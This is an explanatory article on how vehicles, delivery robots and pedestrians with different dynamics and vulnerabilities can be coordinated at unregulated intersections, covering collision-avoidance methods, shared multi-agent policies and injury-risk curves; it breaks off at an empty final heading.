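# Coordinating vehicles, robots and people with different dynamics and unequal vulnerability at unregulated intersections

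## Cars, robots and people at a crossing without signals

Intersection coordination means getting several road users through the same space without a collision or leaving any of them stuck. A traffic light solves most of this problem by giving each direction a turn. Where no light, sign or road marking assigns priority, road users have to work out the order among themselves. Researchers in robotics, traffic engineering and machine learning have looked for ways for automated vehicles to do the same.

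In this field, an agent is anything that moves through the crossing and chooses its own motion, whether a car, a truck, a robot, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Agents are heterogeneous when they differ in how they move, what they weigh and what their goals are, and not only in position and destination. Islam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination*, observed that nearly all earlier studies of traffic shared by robot vehicles and human drivers had assumed vehicles of a single type. On a real street, a car, a delivery robot and a cyclist may arrive within the same few seconds. They differ in how quickly they can stop, turn and get clear, and in how much harm a collision would do them.

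Intersections account for roughly a quarter of traffic deaths and about half of traffic injuries in the United States, according to *About Intersection Safety*, a page of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). In 2022, crashes involving an intersection or a driveway killed 12,036 people in the country, and 4,204 of those deaths involved an intersection with signals. Most of the other deaths happened where there was no traffic light, though many such places have a stop sign.

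### Unsignalized and unregulated intersections

An unsignalized intersection has no traffic light but may have signs. FHWA divides these intersections into those with a stop sign on at least one approach, those with a yield sign on at least one, and uncontrolled ones, which have neither. *Introduction to the UIIG*, the opening of a guide from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) to improving such intersections, uses the same division and reserves "uncontrolled" for places where no traffic control device assigns the right of way. An unregulated intersection is the same as an uncontrolled one, with no light, sign or marking that assigns priority.

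Researchers do not always keep to this usage. *GAMEOPT+* (Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues, 2024), a paper on steering mixed traffic through crossings by computer, uses "unsignalized" for a four-way crossing with no right-of-way regulations. It also attributes 40% of all crashes and 20% of fatalities to unregulated intersections. For the United States, at least, those shares look too high for crossings without even a stop sign. FHWA says only about a quarter of traffic deaths occur at intersections of any kind, and that uncontrolled ones are typically on very quiet rural or residential roads.

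Drivers still have legal duties at an unregulated intersection. Under the default US rules that ITE sets out in *Selection of Appropriate Control*, a driver yields to any vehicle or pedestrian already in the intersection. When two vehicles arrive at about the same time, the one on the left yields to the one on the right, except at a T-junction, where the through street has priority. These rules set priority by who arrived first and from which side, regardless of a vehicle's weight or braking strength.

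Big, busy roads usually have some regulation. But as Islam and colleagues point out, natural disasters, power cuts and equipment faults can turn a signalized intersection into an unregulated one without warning, and road works can leave a temporary layout with no lights.

### The standard crossing

Song and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections*, simulated a crossing that serves well as a standard example. Cars drive along a four-lane, two-way road without signals, and small, wheeled delivery robots cross it along six fixed corridors, four at right angles to the road and two diagonal. At its busiest, the simulation had 10 cars and 15 robots moving at once. Song and Zhang built it to test a method that corrects a learned driving rule by its predicted risk, but the figures they chose for cars and robots are useful apart from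 that method.

| | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Strongest braking | 8 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration | 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Steering | up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) to either side | none: it follows a set line |

A car braking at 8 m/s² loses about 29 km/h every second. The robot's top speed is a walking pace, and it can avoid collisions only by speeding up or slowing down along its corridor. Cars and robots carry the same sensors, including a 360-degree laser scanner.

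A conflict point is a place where the paths of two agents cross or merge. The U.S. Department of Transportation also includes places where paths separate. By that definition, the Federal Highway Administration counts 32 potential conflicts at an ordinary four-leg intersection: 16 where paths cross, 8 where they merge and 8 where they diverge. Robot corridors add more. If each of Song and Zhang's six corridors crosses all four lanes, robots and cars can meet at 24 places, not counting any where two cars or two robots can meet.

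This simulation has no pedestrians, cyclists or heavy vehicles. A real crossing would have them, so the standard example needs an occasional pedestrian, cyclist and loaded truck.

### How agents move, and which of them are vulnerable

An agent's dynamics are the way its motion responds to its controls, including its limits on speed, braking and turning. Roboticists distinguish two broad types. A holonomic agent can accelerate in any direction. A pedestrian comes close to this, since somebody who notices a car can step back or sideways without first turning round. A nonholonomic agent cannot move sideways at will, and cars and bicycles are both of this type. For a car the restriction has a simple mathematical form. Let (x, y) be the midpoint of the rear axle and θ the angle between the car's heading and the x-axis. As long as the tires do not skid,

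ẋ sin θ − ẏ cos θ = 0,

where ẋ and ẏ are the car's speeds along the two axes. The expression on the left is the car's sideways speed, so the equation means that the car never has any.

A car cannot move sideways, but a driver can get it into almost any parking space by going back and forth a few times. The restriction mainly limits how quickly a car can reach a position, which is what matters at a crossing. The delivery robot has less freedom than the car because no sequence of maneuvers can take it off its corridor.

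Dynamics describe what an agent can do to avoid a collision, but not what happens to it in one. People without a vehicle's protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists, are usually called vulnerable road users. Official definitions agree on those two groups but differ on who else counts. The European Commission uses the definition in an EU directive on intelligent transport systems, which adds motorcyclists and people with disabilities or reduced mobility. *Safety of Vulnerable Road Users*, by PIARC (the World Road Association), records the US definition, which may also include older drivers, although they sit inside a vehicle. The European project FAME, in its entry *Vulnerable road user* (2025), follows an international standard in defining the term relatively, as a road user more vulnerable to injury than a typical occupant of a car, lorry, bus or coach.

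All of these definitions concern people, but a delivery robot carries nobody. Song and Zhang name "asymmetric vulnerability" as one of three main difficulties of their crossing, meaning that a collision with a car is catastrophic for the robot. For the robot, this means a loss of property, but the same collision could kill a pedestrian. Pedestrians also do not follow set lines, so a method that keeps robots from being hit may or may not work for them.

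### Who makes the decisions

Under central coordination, one controller directs all the agents. In *GAMEOPT+*, vehicles within a set distance of the crossing send the controller their position, speed and intended direction over a wireless link. The controller computes an order of entry and sends each vehicle a target speed. Suriyarachchi and colleagues assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, which a real radio link would not guarantee. According to the survey *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), vehicles in such a scheme cannot influence the policies that the intersection manager enforces.

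When one controller directs all the agents, they follow a single consistent plan. The computation this requires grows rapidly with the number of agents, as Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of how robots share tight spaces such as doorways and corridor crossings. A more basic obstacle at a crossing with people is that a controller can direct only agents that receive and obey its commands, and pedestrians do neither.

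Under decentralized coordination, each agent decides for itself from what it observes. Song and Zhang's cars and robots do this, as do the physical robots in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023). That paper describes trials in a doorway, a hallway and a corridor intersection with small model racing cars, a wheeled robot and the four-legged robot Spot. These robots had no central controller and exchanged no messages. Besides collision, a crossing can fail through deadlock, when agents block one another and nobody moves. Deadlock is a common result of caution, and Chandra and colleagues report that roboticists frequently see robots avoid collisions by not moving at all.

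Whether agents can communicate is a separate matter from who decides, although the two often go together. A central controller needs messages to work, while agents that decide for themselves may or may not have them. In the simulation by Islam and colleagues, each robot vehicle decides for itself whether to stop or go, but it uses queue lengths and waiting times that it could obtain only over a wireless link. Cyclists and pedestrians send no such data, so other agents have to infer what they are about to do from how they move.

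Many decentralized methods depend on a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The policy is often a trained neural network. Islam and colleagues trained theirs in simulation, where software repeatedly ran the traffic and adjusted the network to raise its reward, a running score. Choosing Go added more to the reward the longer vehicles in that direction had been waiting, and choosing Stop subtracted the same amount. Any conflict with another vehicle subtracted one point, whether that vehicle was a small car or a truck. Each vehicle had only partial observation. It received data such as the queues and whether the intersection was occupied, but not what the other drivers intended.

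### Ability to avoid and harm if hit

The main differences between agents are in their ability to avoid a collision and the harm they would suffer in one. Their ability to avoid a collision depends on their dynamics and on how early they detect each other. The harm asymmetry of a pair is the difference between the harm a given collision does to one party and the harm it does to the other.

Differences in dynamics and vulnerability are both reasons for a car to do most of the avoiding when it meets a delivery robot. The car can brake eight times as hard as the robot and can also steer, and a collision would wreck the robot rather than the car. A robot at walking pace needs very little room to stop, but on the whole the car has more options.

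Islam and colleagues model a loaded semi-trailer of 15,000 kg and a car of 1,500 kg. The truck brakes at 4 m/s² and the car at 4.5, a difference that would hardly matter on its own. (Song and Zhang's car brakes at 8, but that setting comes from a different simulation and isn't comparable with this truck's.) But the truck also accelerates at only 1.0 m/s², against the car's 2.6, and is 16.5 meters long, against the car's 5, so it takes much longer to get out of the way. The car should therefore give way if ability decides, but the truck should take the greater care if harm decides, because it is ten times as heavy and a collision would hurt the people in the car far more.

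The disagreement is sharper when the same truck meets a pedestrian. The pedestrian can step back almost at once but the truck needs longer to stop, so a rule based only on the ability to avoid a collision would leave most of the avoiding to the person the collision would kill.

Two accidents with delivery robots suggest that weight does not determine who gets hurt. Both happened at crossings with signals, so they are evidence about harm but not about unregulated traffic. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a collision between a driverless Waymo taxi and a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Los Angeles on December 27, 2024. According to the federal crash report, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, the taxi was turning right on a green light at 4 mph while the robot crossed against a don't-walk signal. The report lists no injuries.

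The other accident happened in Tallinn on October 26, 2026. A delivery robot entered a crosswalk against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Up to nine people on the bus were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus was far heavier than the robot, and its standing passengers fell because of the braking.

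## Why one model of motion does not fit every agent

Many coordination methods assume that all agents are identical. Song and Zhang argue that this assumption fails at a crossing shared by cars and delivery robots, because a car moves in two dimensions and a robot only along its line. A method can make this assumption when it sets how long agents have to stop and get clear, predicts their movements, or trains the policy they follow.

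### Stopping and getting clear

An agent that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops in v/a seconds, over a distance of v²/2a. Song and Zhang's car, braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), needs 12.1 m and 1.7 seconds. Their robot, braking at 1 m/s² from 5 km/h (1.39 m/s), needs 1.0 m and 1.4 seconds. The car and the robot take almost the same time to stop, but the car travels about twelve times as far. Any delay before braking widens the difference. Agents in their simulation choose a new action every 100 milliseconds, during which the car covers another 1.4 m and the robot 0.14 m.

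An agent that has entered a lane also needs time to clear it. The robot takes 2.5 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane at top speed, and longer from a standstill. In 2.5 seconds, a car driving along that lane covers 35 m. The table compares the robot with a car that pulls out of a side street and crosses the same road. The crossing car has to travel an extra 5 m before its rear is clear, while the robot's length is small enough to ignore.

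| | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to stop from top speed | 12.1 m | 1.0 m |
| Time to stop from top speed | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Time to clear one lane from a standstill | 2.1 s | 3.2 s |
| Time to clear four lanes from a standstill | 3.1 s | 10.8 s |

Under a simple gap rule, an agent crosses if the next vehicle is at least a certain number of seconds away. If a planner sets this threshold at four seconds for the whole road, a crossing car has almost a second to spare. A robot that follows the same rule has gone only 4.6 m after four seconds, so it is in the second lane when the next car arrives there.

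The oncoming car could still prevent the collision, because it was 56 m away when the robot set off. But if its planner also treats the robot as a car, it will predict that the road will be clear after 3.1 seconds. By then the car is less than 13 m from the robot's path and needs 12.1 m to stop, so if it brakes even 100 milliseconds later, it can't stop in time. The robot's short stopping distance doesn't help either, because the robot would stop in the second lane.

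Raising the threshold to 11 seconds for everyone would protect the robot but delay the cars. If vehicles pass at random, one every six seconds on average, about 60% of the gaps are long enough for a car to cross but only 17% for a robot. A gap rule therefore needs a different threshold for each type of agent.

Islam and colleagues modeled a loaded truck and a car that stop from 50 km/h in similar distances, 24 m and 21 m. From a standstill, however, the truck takes 7.8 seconds to clear four lanes, while the car takes 3.8.

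### Velocity obstacles and the equal split

A gap rule settles when to enter the road. For agents that are already moving toward each other, roboticists often use the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead an agent into a collision within a given time. Treat agents A and B as discs with radii r_A and r_B. Let p be the position of B minus that of A, and v the velocity of A minus that of B. The discs overlap at time t if

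‖v − p/t‖ < (r_A + r_B)/t.

The velocity obstacle contains every velocity of A relative to B that would cause a collision within the next τ seconds. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (London, 2025) writes it as a union of discs, one for each time t up to τ. The discs form a cone with a rounded tip that opens in the direction from A to B.

If the current relative velocity lies inside the cone, there is some smallest change, u, that would take it to the edge. Someone has to supply that change. If both agents supplied all of it, they would overcorrect, return to their old courses and overcorrect again. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a method by Jur van den Berg and colleagues, prevents this by having each agent make half the correction. With n as the direction pointing straight out of the cone at that edge, agent A may choose any new velocity v′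 for which

(v′ − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0.

This condition permits every velocity on one side of a straight line in the space of possible velocities. Agent B's condition is the mirror image. An agent with several neighbors has one such line for each of them, and picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one. If every agent follows the rule exactly, no pair collides within τ seconds, and they need no messages or central controller.

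In the standard crossing, a car drives east and a robot heads north, both at top speed and two seconds from their conflict point. A disc drawn around the car has a radius of about 2.7 m, and one around the robot about 0.3 m, so their centers must stay 3 m apart. Because the centers would otherwise meet in two seconds, the rule requires a total velocity change of 3 m ÷ 2 s = 1.5 m/s, half from each agent. The robot slows by 0.75 m/s, the car drifts north at 0.75 m/s, and the car passes in front.

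This solution suits neither agent well. The drift would carry the car 1.5 m sideways, enough to leave a 3.5 m lane. The car cannot make its half of the correction by braking, because a slower car would no longer pass in front of the robot, even though braking to a stop would avoid the collision. A correction of the same size would let the robot go first, but the robot would have to speed up, and it is already at its top speed.

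The correction depends only on positions, velocities and radii. If a pedestrian of the same size and speed replaced the robot, the pedestrian's half of the correction would still be 0.75 m/s. The equal split does not depend on which agent is better able to avoid the collision or which one the collision would hurt.

### When an agent cannot make its half

Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues (2014), in *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing*, list the assumptions behind ORCA's guarantee: both agents observe exactly the same relative position and velocity, each makes its half of the correction, and each can adopt any velocity instantly. No physical agent meets the last condition, and a car at 50 km/h falls far short of it.

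Conroy and colleagues also analyzed the case where one agent ignores the other. The cooperating agent makes half the correction needed, detects that a collision is still coming, and makes half of the remaining correction. After four rounds, only a sixteenth is left. The agent never quite reaches a safe velocity, but it approaches one exponentially fast. Conroy and colleagues conclude that slightly overstating the agents' radii is enough in most practical cases. They reach a similar result for agents that can change their velocity only gradually.

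This argument assumes that the velocity obstacle barely changes from one round to the next, and that the cooperating agent can make the whole correction if it has to. The robot in the example can't, because if the car holds its course, the robot has to slow down by 1.5 m/s, and it is moving at only 1.39 m/s. The correction equals the required miss distance divided by the time left, so it grows as the robot waits and doubles to 3 m/s with one second left.

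The physical tests were encouraging but used two identical agents. Human operators flew two small quadrotor helicopters at each other 108 times while ORCA adjusted their commands, and the aircraft never collided. In 28 trials both aircraft first dodged to the same side, as people do in corridors, because sensor noise gave them different estimates of their relative motion. In six trials one aircraft failed to track the other and flew straight on, so the other had to avoid it alone. Those six trials came closest to an unequal encounter, but the two aircraft were still equally agile.

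Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* that an agent with limited acceleration can choose a collision-free target velocity and still collide before reaching it. The car is especially at risk because it travels 12.1 m while slowing to a stop.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to enlarge the disc around each agent, so that small errors and delays use up the margin instead of causing a collision. According to Conroy and colleagues, this also works for robots that steer by turning their two wheels at different speeds, but it doesn't extend to more complicated dynamics. Larger discs also take up more of the road. A disc large enough to contain the car's stopping distance would be 24 m across on a road only 14 m wide, so no robot could cross in front of the car.

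A planner can also define the obstacle over controls instead of velocities. A driver controls the steering and the pedals, which determine the car's velocity. For each possible control, the planner can predict the resulting path under that agent's own dynamics and forbid any control that leads to a collision. The car's obstacle then covers combinations of steering and acceleration, while the robot's covers acceleration alone. In 2015, Daman Bareiss and van den Berg combined several versions of this idea in one framework that allows each robot its own nonlinear dynamics and keeps the reciprocal rule.

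That framework is overly cautious. As Davis, Karamouzas and Guy (2019) explain in *NH-TTC*, it represents a series of controls by a single target velocity and uses straight lines to separate permitted targets from forbidden ones. The real boundary is curved, so the lines also exclude many safe choices, as ORCA's line excluded braking to a stop in the example above. In Davis and colleagues' simulation of plain ORCA, one robot faced two coming the other way and stayed still until they had gone around it.

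Gao and colleagues calculate which constant accelerations would lead to a collision, check each point on the boundary of that set against the whole future path, and place their dividing lines as close to that boundary as they can. Their method scaled to 1,000 agents in simulation and worked on physical robots, including in encounters with pedestrians. But it models a holonomic robot, so a car would need a further step to turn the chosen acceleration into steering and braking it can carry out.

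NH-TTC, short for non-holonomic time-to-collision, does without dividing lines. It gives every control c a cost and searches for a cheap one:

cost(c) = ‖x(c) − g‖ + 1/T(c).

Here x(c) is the agent's predicted position after one second of holding that control, g is its goal, and T(c) is the time until the first predicted collision. The second term is zero if no collision is predicted within five seconds, and grows without limit as a collision gets closer. The planner starts from a control, calculates which small change would lower the cost, makes that change and repeats. This is difficult where the cost jumps. A tiny turn of the wheel can change a glancing collision into a near miss, and at that point the cost has no well-defined slope. Davis and colleagues use the slope on one side of the jump and keep the best control found so far.

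The planner can handle a mixed group because it needs only a formula for how each agent moves. In one simulation, five agents with five different kinds of motion, from a freely moving disc to a simple car, swapped places across a circle without colliding. In a harder test, a single agent moved among 40 obstacles that made no attempt to avoid it. With ten milliseconds to plan each step, an agent with realistic car dynamics was free of collisions in 99.7% of frames. But each run had 1,000 frames, so an average run still had about three frames with a collision. Davis and colleagues note that the obstacles could box the agent in and make a collision unavoidable.

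The method has other limits:

- **One control at a time.** The planner considers only paths that result from holding a single control. Slowing down for a robot and then speeding up again takes two, so the car can do this only by planning afresh as it goes.
- **Local search.** The planner may settle on a control that is better than its neighbors but not the best available. More planning time generally helped, though most of the improvement came in the first five milliseconds.
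- **One disc per agent.** A disc suits a delivery robot but not a car. In lanes 3.5 m wide, two cars passing side by side would count as colliding, since their discs need 5.4 m between centers. Davis and colleagues suggest covering each vehicle with a row of smaller discs.
- **Low speeds.** Most of the simulations, and all the tests with physical robots, had a top speed of 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of the delivery robot's.

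NH-TTC also keeps the equal split. When other agents are avoiding collisions too, each one changes its control halfway from the previous value to the best new one. Better models of motion describe what each agent can do, but not how much of the avoiding it should do. London calls equal responsibility unrealistic and replaces the one-half in ORCA with a share that varies with the other agent's speed, acceleration and distance. Some later control barrier functions, which limit how fast a measure of safety may fall, set the share according to each agent's capabilities.

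### One policy for every agent

Training can also make agents behave alike. When several agents learn together, researchers often give them all the same neural network, which is called parameter sharing. This is efficient because every agent's experience improves the same network, but it can prevent the agents from taking different roles.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. They earn a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with different policies can earn 1 every time. Agents that share a policy, and have nothing to tell them apart, must all choose 0 with the same probability, θ. Their expected reward is

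2 × θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2),

which is largest when θ is one half. The best they can do is therefore 2/2ⁿ.

Counting the outcomes for four agents shows this. If each agent in effect tosses a fair coin, there are 16 equally likely outcomes. Only 0011 and 1100 are rewarded, so the expected reward is 1/8. Any bias in the coin lowers it. With 20 agents, the expected reward falls to about two in a million.

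The statement is correct, but the exponential loss depends on how narrowly the game defines success. If any even split of the agents counted as success, four agents would earn the reward in six of the 16 outcomes, an average of three eighths, and twenty agents would still average about 18%. A crossing is usually closer to this looser definition, because it often matters little which agent goes first as long as they don't all go at once. For two agents at one conflict point, where one has to go and the other wait, the average is one half under both definitions.

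Kuba and colleagues also tried sharing on simulated bodies whose joints are divided among several agents. Sharing made the policies learned by their own training method worse, more so with six agents than with two. The shared version still outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

The argument's weak point is that the agents in the counterexample receive identical observations. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a single policy can reproduce any collection of individual policies if every observation carries a tag identifying the agent. Because the tags make the agents' observations different, the shared policy can read the tag and do what that agent's own policy would have done. In the four-agent game, the network can learn to output 0 for the first two agents and 1 for the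 others, which earns the full reward.

Terry and colleagues also deal with agents that have different controls. A car's policy has to output two numbers, for acceleration and steering, while the delivery robot's outputs only one. The shared network can output two numbers for each agent, and the robot discards the second.

At a crossing, the tag could identify either the individual agent or its type. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) notes that individual tags fix the size of the network's input to the number of agents in training. This is a serious limitation on a street, where the number of agents changes constantly. A type tag has no such limit, but it can't distinguish two cars, so the network has to tell them apart by other differences, such as their positions and speeds.

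A network that can represent different behaviors may still fail to learn them. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, trained agents on one game that rewards them for choosing different actions and another that rewards them for choosing the same one. With four agents, the average rewards were:

| | Different actions rewarded | Same action rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 0.74 | 0.32 |
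| One shared policy | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One shared policy with individual tags | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The tag recovered less than a third of the performance lost to sharing in the first game, and it made performance worse in the second. Separate policies had the opposite weakness, because agents that learn separately have trouble settling on a common action.

Tessera and colleagues attribute the poor result with tags to conflicting updates, where training one agent changes the network's parameters in ways that undo what another has learned. In the game that rewards different actions, the shared network did better when they gave it only the tag, without the observations. They address the conflict with a second network that uses the tag to generate a separate set of parameters for each agent.

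There is some doubt about this explanation. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined tasks with distinct phases and also found that a single policy performed worse than specialized ones as the required behaviors diverged. The results suggested that the gap came from having to fit many behaviors into one policy. Conflicting updates were not the main reason, and enlarging the network did not help. The study looked at phases of a task rather than different agents, so both explanations could be right in their own settings.

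A compromise is for similar agents to share a policy. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) describes a method that groups agents with similar tasks and trains one policy for each group. At an intersection, the groups are largely known in advance, so cars could share one policy and delivery robots another.

The value of separate policies also depends on the reward and on what the agents observe. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) compared teams whose members all divide their effort the same way with teams free to specialize. Suppose there are two tasks, each task's score is the effort of its most committed agent, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. Identical agents put half their effort into each task and earn one half, while specialists earn 1. If each task's score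 is instead the effort of its least committed agent, specializing gains nothing.

In simulations of games such as tag and football, separate policies lost their advantage as agents observed more, because a shared network could then distinguish their roles. This suggests that at a mixed crossing, the network's observations should include each agent's length, top speed and braking limit as well as its type. The suggestion is tentative because the studies of policy sharing described here did not involve street traffic.

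## How unequal harm is measured

How badly a collision would hurt each party depends on several things, starting with mass.

### Mass and change of speed

Suppose agents A and B, with masses m_A and m_B, collide at a closing speed v and then move on together. They push on each other equally hard for the same length of time, so m_A × Δv_A = m_B × Δv_B, where Δv is an agent's change of speed. Both end up with the same velocity, so the two changes add up to v. Solving for A gives

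Δv_A = v × m_B / (m_A + m_B).

Each agent's change of speed is the closing speed times the other agent's share of their total mass. The table shows these changes for collisions with a 1,500 kg car at a closing speed of 30 km/h. The masses of the robot and the cyclist are round figures, and the truck is the loaded semi-trailer that Islam and colleagues modeled.

| The car collides with | Car's change of speed | Other party's change of speed |
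|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, 50 kg | 1.0 km/h | 29.0 km/h |
| Cyclist and bicycle, 90 kg | 1.7 km/h | 28.3 km/h |
| Loaded truck, 15,000 kg | 27.3 km/h | 2.7 km/h |

The people in the car would barely feel the first two collisions, but in the third their speed would change ten times as much as the truck's. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, cite a proposal that would allow 80 km/h where cars can meet head-on, but only 50 km/h where trucks mix with them. The imbalance is larger still when a vehicle hits an unprotected person. According to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, a light car has about 10 times the person's mass, and a 50-ton lorry nearly 700 times.

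The formula is least informative about the lightest agents. A 75 kg pedestrian's velocity changes by 95% of the closing speed in a collision with the car and 99.5% with the truck, but injury records show a larger difference in danger. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues compared 3,112 pedestrians hit by passenger vehicles in Germany with 154 hit by trucks and buses. The heavy vehicles were more likely to cause serious injuries at low speeds. The underside of the vehicle caused 20% of the worst injuries in heavy-vehicle collisions, against 6% with passenger vehicles. The formula misses this difference because injuries from being run over have little to do with the momentum exchanged in the first impact.

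A glancing blow is less severe than the formula predicts, because the two bodies do not move together after the impact. In *Refinements in Benchmarking for Vulnerable Road User Collisions*, Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano of the robotaxi company Waymo treat a pedestrian's contact with the side of a car at 15 mph as equivalent to a frontal impact at 10 mph.

The formula also covers only the first impact, not the fall that usually follows. Campolettano and colleagues cite findings that almost everyone falls when hit at 10 mph (16 km/h) or more, and that the ground caused the injury in over half of pedestrian collisions below 30 km/h.

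### From impact speed to injury

Crash researchers grade injuries from 0 (none) to 6 (currently untreatable) and commonly call a person seriously injured if their worst injury is grade 3 or higher. An injury risk curve gives the probability of such an injury at each impact speed.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. With the sample's average age, sex and vehicle height filled in, their formula for serious or fatal injury becomes

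p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.35 − 0.091v)),

where v is the impact speed in km/h. The risk reaches 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at a little under 50 km/h. Each extra km/h raises the odds of serious injury by about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 13%. Over 10 km/h, that multiplies the odds by 2.6, or by anything from 2.0 to 3.4 across the interval. Age matters too. For a 70-year-old, the formula gives a risk of about 20% at 24 km/h, twice the average.

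The risk of death rises at higher speeds, and estimates of it differ more. Monfort and Mueller estimate that it reaches 10% at 50 km/h. Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, used American crashes from the 1990s and found that it reached 10% at 39 km/h. In recent German data, it reached 10% at 56 km/h. The two American estimates of the speed at which the risk reaches 50% are close, at 68 and 65 km/h.

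Vehicle shape explains part of the difference between countries. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the front edge of the hood was 75 cm high on the median car and 109 cm high on the median pickup. A low hood hits the legs and tends to roll a person up onto the car, while a high one hits the torso and is more likely to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path. At 24 km/h the risk of serious injury was 9% for the car and 11% for the pickup, but at 56 km/h the risks were 52% and 91%. The risk curve for American cars alone was close to the German one, which came mostly from cars. The pickup figures are less certain because only 18 of the 202 vehicles were pickups. The effect of hood height on deaths was not statistically significant.

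### The missing minor crashes

All such curves depend on which crashes are in the data. Campolettano and colleagues cite estimates that police records include only 44–75% of reportable collisions with pedestrians and 7–46% of those with cyclists. The missing collisions are mostly minor. If every serious injury were recorded but only half of the other collisions were, a recorded risk of 10% would mean one serious injury for every nine other recorded collisions. There would actually be 18 other collisions, so the true risk would be 1 in 19, or 5.3%.

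Monfort and Mueller weighted their sample to match the national mix of injuries in police-reported crashes. This corrects for the over-representation of severe cases in their databases, but not for unreported crashes. The average impact speed in their sample was 43 km/h. In dash-camera footage from New York City, Campolettano and colleagues found a median collision speed of only 8 km/h for pedestrians. The footage is also incomplete, since it yielded fewer pedestrian collisions per mile than the police reports did.

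A second dash-camera study suggests another reason why minor collisions are missing from injury data. In *Characterising vulnerable road user evasive manoeuvring in real-world crashes*, Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano reviewed 522 collisions. The pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist appeared to notice the vehicle in 63% of them, and tried to get out of the way in about 87% of those cases. Someone who partly succeeds may be hit but not hurt, and so never appear in the data. A risk curve based on injuries therefore overstates the risk at low speeds.

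Missing crashes can also make fast impacts look too safe. Lubbe and colleagues studied 2,235 belted front-seat occupants of modern cars in a German database that records only crashes with a suspected injury. When they estimated how many uninjured occupants were missing and added them, the speed at which the risk of serious injury reached 10% fell from 140 km/h to 70 km/h for people sitting on the side that another car hit. Without the uninjured occupants, slow crashes had looked almost as dangerous as fast ones, so the estimated risk rose too slowly with speed.

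### Braking before impact

With the correction, Lubbe and colleagues found that car occupants reach a 10% risk of serious injury at 70–75 km/h in every type of crash they studied. The 95% intervals were widest for cars hitting fixed objects (55–100 km/h) and narrowest for side impacts (65–80 km/h). A pedestrian reaches the same risk at about a third of that speed. The samples come from different countries and the researchers handled missing crashes differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

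At urban speeds, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury therefore rises much more steeply with impact speed than a car occupant's. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h before impact lowers the pedestrian's risk from 55% to 33%, according to Monfort and Mueller's formula. (Their discussion gives a larger drop, which doesn't fit the formula.) The same braking can't lower a car occupant's risk by more than 10 percentage points, because that risk starts below 10%.

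The car in the standard crossing brakes at 8 m/s², so it loses those 10 km/h in 4.3 m, or about a third of a second. The next table shows what happens if it is traveling at 50 km/h and brakes for only part of the 12.1 m it needs to stop.

| Distance braked before impact | Impact speed | Pedestrian's risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50 km/h | 55% |
| 3 m | 43 km/h | 40% |
| 6 m | 35 km/h | 24% |
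| 9 m | 25 km/h | 11% |

Each meter of braking reduces the risk by about five percentage points. A planner that considers only whether a collision will happen would treat all four rows alike and would have no reason to brake once the collision was certain.

### Expected harm

Expected harm combines the two quantities:

expected harm = probability of collision × severity if it happens.

Severity here can be the probability of a serious injury, taken from a curve like the ones above. The total expected harm of an encounter is the sum of each party's expected harm.

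If a car hits a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters, a million encounters produce 100 collisions. Those collisions cause about 10 serious injuries at a crossing where traffic calming keeps impacts to 24 km/h, and about 55 at one where impacts happen at 50 km/h. The faster crossing would need fewer than a fifth as many collisions as the slower one to be safer. If the faster crossing's 100 collisions were instead between cars and delivery robots, they might wreck 100 robots and seriously injure nobody.

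The comparison also depends on which injuries are counted. The fast crossing is five or six times as harmful as the slow one when measured by serious injuries, but more than 20 times as harmful when measured by deaths, because the risk of death is about 0.4% at 24 km/h and close to 10% at 50 km/h. Some planners already use such harm estimates to select movements, so the designer's decision about which injuries to count will affect the movements they select.

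### Whose harm counts

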